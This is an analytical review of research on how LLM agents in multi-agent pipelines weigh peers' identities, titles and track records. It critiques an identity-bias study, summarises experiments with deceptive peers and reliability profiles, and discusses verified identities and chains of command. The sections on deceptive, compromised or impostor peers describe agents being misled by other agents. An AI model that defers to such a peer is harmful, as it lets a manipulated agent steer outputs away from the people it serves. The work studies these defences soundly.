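Model identifiers travel through the pipeline along three channels:

- A fact-checking model sends its findings to the advocates before they score anything, with its identifier attached.
- The advocates send their scores to the supervisor with their identifiers. The supervisor is a fixed rule rather than a language model, so names can't influence it.
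- In the second round, each advocate receives the other two advocates' scores and reasoning with their identifiers.

Dietrich ran four configurations. Three used a single model for all the advocates (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2). The fourth was the mix that TRUST uses in production, with Gemini as the critical advocate, GPT as the balanced advocate and Claude as the charitable advocate. The fact-checker was always Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 30 statements covered ideological positions, disputed empirical claims and current US politics, and each went through the pipeline five times per condition. Dietrich also lowered the threshold for the second round so that it would happen more often.

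He adapted the identity bias coefficient to numerical scores. For each score, he recorded how many points the advocate moved toward the average of the other two between rounds. In his example, GPT-5.2 first scored the argument of a minimum-wage statement 0, while the other advocates gave it −1 and 0. GPT-5.2 then changed its score to −1, which counts as moving one point toward its peers, although it passed their average of −0.5. The table gives the average movement, or pull, with names visible and hidden.

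| Advocates | Names visible | Hidden in second round only | Difference | Names visible (repeat) | Hidden everywhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.220 | 0.230 | −0.009 | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 |
| All Gemini | 0.407 | 0.425 | −0.018 | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 |
| All GPT | 0.644 | 0.641 | +0.003 | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 |
| Mixed | 0.354 | 0.351 | +0.003 | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 |

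Hiding names only in the second round made almost no difference. Hiding the fact-checker's name as well reduced the pull in the three single-model configurations and increased it in the mixed one. Dietrich concludes that the two channels work in opposite directions and cancel out, so anyone testing only one would wrongly find no bias.

The design doesn't support that explanation. When only the second-round names were hidden, the fact-checker's name was visible in both versions, so the difference between them excludes its effect and leaves nothing for the second-round names to cancel. The near-zero results mean that the second-round names had little effect. Dietrich also suggests that the fact-checker's name strengthens a shared identity among advocates that run on the same model. But the fact-checker shared a model with all three advocates only in the Gemini configuration, and the largest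 effect was in the GPT one.

Chance could explain the whole pattern. The standard deviations run from about 0.18 to 0.32, and Dietrich says that none of the differences reaches two standard errors and that readers should treat them as directional estimates. The two columns with names visible come from identical conditions, yet they differ by 0.062 for Gemini and 0.037 for the mixed configuration. Both differences are larger than the effect of hiding the names everywhere. If the four signs were random, the single-model configurations would all have the opposite sign to the mixed one in 2 of 16 outcomes. Only the GPT effect is much larger than the difference between its two identical conditions, and GPT advocates reached the second round least often, in 58 of 150 runs with names visible.

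Dietrich works on the TRUST project and had recommended hiding model names in an earlier theoretical paper. He declares no conflict of interest and writes that the new results validate the recommendation. However, the pull rose slightly in the production configuration when the names were hidden, so the results there, if they show anything, are evidence against hiding names. He also says mixed ensembles have a lower baseline pull, which is true relative to the Gemini and GPT configurations but not the Claude one. Political statements have no correct score, so the study can't show whether moving toward the other advocates made the grades better or worse.

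The map of channels is more useful than the measurements, because a developer who removed names only from the advocates' discussion would still leave one in the fact-checker's report, which every advocate reads before forming a view.

### What anonymity costs

Suppose two agents answer yes/no questions independently, one with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%. A third agent that knows which is which can follow the better one and be right 90% of the time. If it can't tell them apart or judge their answers, it has to guess whenever they disagree, which happens on 42% of questions, and its accuracy falls to 75%.

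No copy is more reliable than another in a team of five copies of one model, so hiding their identities removes no information about reliability. The accuracy results from the debate experiments therefore don't show that hiding identities is harmless in a team whose members differ in ability. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be informative when it reflects real expertise, and they ran a small test of how hiding it affects deference to an expert. Qwen2.5-7B agents with different personas debated the medical questions, and agents adopted the answer of the "Doctor" persona 52.2% of the time with identities visible and 34.8% with them hidden. For a generic "Assistant" persona, the rates were 64.3% and 42.9%, so adoption fell by a third for both personas.

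The test can't settle the question, because the two personas were about equally accurate when working alone (around 80%), so there was no difference in expertise to lose. The published debate prompt has no field for a peer's role, so the receiving agents may never have seen the word "doctor". The sample also seems tiny, since the published rates match 12 and 8 cases out of 23 for the doctor, and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant.

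### Track records

A prompt can keep the useful part of an identity without a famous name or title by showing how each peer has performed. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the questions and its peers' answers from five earlier rounds, followed by a new question and the peers' answers to it. This history, as the paper defines it, leaves out the correct answers, so the agent has to judge the earlier answers itself.

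The first experiments used two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the task, rewarding correct final answers. When the peers also explained their current answers, both models scored 86.5% on math problems. To test whether the models used the peers' history, the researchers swapped the peers' reliability in the final round, so the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. Accuracy should have dropped sharply if the models relied on the record, but it fell only to 81.1% and 83.8%. The models were mostly judging the latest messages and ignoring the record.

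Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer, and in one version it also names the most reliable peer. In the second, it sees the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. The split stops the model from judging its peers by their latest messages. When the researchers instead used a single stage and rewarded a model for naming the reliable peer, its accuracy on math problems with bare answers dropped from 73.0% to 62.2%, because it learned to guess which peer was reliable from clues in the current round.

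The main tests used four peers and harder questions. In the natural setting, the peers were one strong model and three weak ones, all trying to answer correctly. In the deceptive setting, one peer always argued for the right answer and the other three argued for wrong ones. The table shows how accurately four larger models with no special training answered MMLU-Pro questions when the peers gave their reasoning.

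| Model | Natural, no history | Natural, with profiles | Deceptive, no history | Deceptive, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-30B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.6% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.6% | 86.7% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

Profiles helped far more against deceptive peers. This test set has 90 questions, so a gain of 1.1 points in the natural setting is one more correct answer, while the gains in the deceptive setting are 5 to 10 answers. Gemini 3 Pro's 100% on the GPQA test set, with bare answers and deceptive peers, is 40 out of 40. The deceptive setting also suits the method unusually well, because one peer is always right and an agent that finds it can copy its answers.

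An agent that uses the record also becomes easier to mislead if the record becomes inaccurate. When the researchers swapped the peers' reliability, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash using profiles fell by more than 40%. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents may rely too much on a peer that used to be reliable and has since failed or been compromised. A working system would need to keep updating its records. A record also does not measure the competence of the agent reading it, which Kawada and Kellis showed also matters for when to consult a source.

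### How far a record carries

An agent with a good record on one kind of task may be no better than average on another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how six models apply a source's record on one kind of task to other claims, using two invented villagers who forecast a river's level every week. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10, and the prompt showed every forecast beside its outcome. The models then read various claims endorsed by one villager or the other and rated how likely each was to be true, from 0 to 100.

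The better forecaster's endorsement of a new river forecast added 15.5 to 41.1 points more than the other forecaster's. In five models, much of this difference carried over to a different subject, the natural causes of village events, such as whether conditions in the goat pens caused a recurring fever. The difference there was 18.2 to 30.3 points, and for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 it was slightly larger than for river forecasts. It hardly carried over in Llama-3.3-70B, where it was 3.3 points.

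The same five models gave the record almost no weight for spiritual explanations of the same events, with differences of at most 5.8 points. This may be partly because they rated these explanations near zero to begin with, but in three of the five a large gap remained when Guan asked them to answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits.

Guan never says what caused the fever, so none of these ratings counts as an error. But skill at predicting river levels is weak evidence of knowledge about fevers, and agents in a pipeline could easily make the same kind of inference, for example by trusting another agent's legal advice because its code reviews have been accurate. Keeping separate accuracy records for each type of task would make that less likely.

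### Verified identities

A track record is useful only if the agent now using a name is the one that earned the record. The name can be a pseudonym such as "Agent 2", which does not identify the company or model, but an impostor can copy a pseudonym as easily as a real name. Kawada and Kellis recommend a cryptographic check. The software would then attach the name, and the model would never have to judge whether a claimed identity is genuine.

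Verification establishes who sent a message, but not how much weight to give it. Software could truthfully certify every title in a team even when one model plays all the roles. A model that overreacts to the words "domain expert" would probably also overreact to them when they are verified, and might do so more if the prompt stated that they were. The label experiments in earlier sections all used unverified labels, so they can't show whether models treat verified ones differently.

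### Authority to instruct and reasons to believe

Developers also publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) tells models to follow a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as "a framework for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation". Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, was published on 21 January 2026. Anthropic's summary of it lists three kinds of "principals" that its model Claude serves: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users.

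By that list, another agent would count as a principal only if it filled one of those positions, for example by acting as the user. Calling itself a team leader would not be enough. But both schemes are about who may give instructions, and in most label experiments the peer gives none. A message like "Jack (team leader): I choose (C)" only reports Jack's answer, so a model could follow its chain of command perfectly and still give that answer too much weight.

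The distinction can become unclear when a prompt's author gives the roles authority, as Barkett's status descriptions did. Published rules are also weak evidence of what models do. OpenAI notes in the Model Spec that its production models don't yet fully reflect it.

A direct test would have the same titled peer send an instruction in one condition and only an answer in the other. The title should give the instruction no extra force unless the operator or user had granted the peer that authority. The weight the answer deserves would depend on how often that peer had been right.
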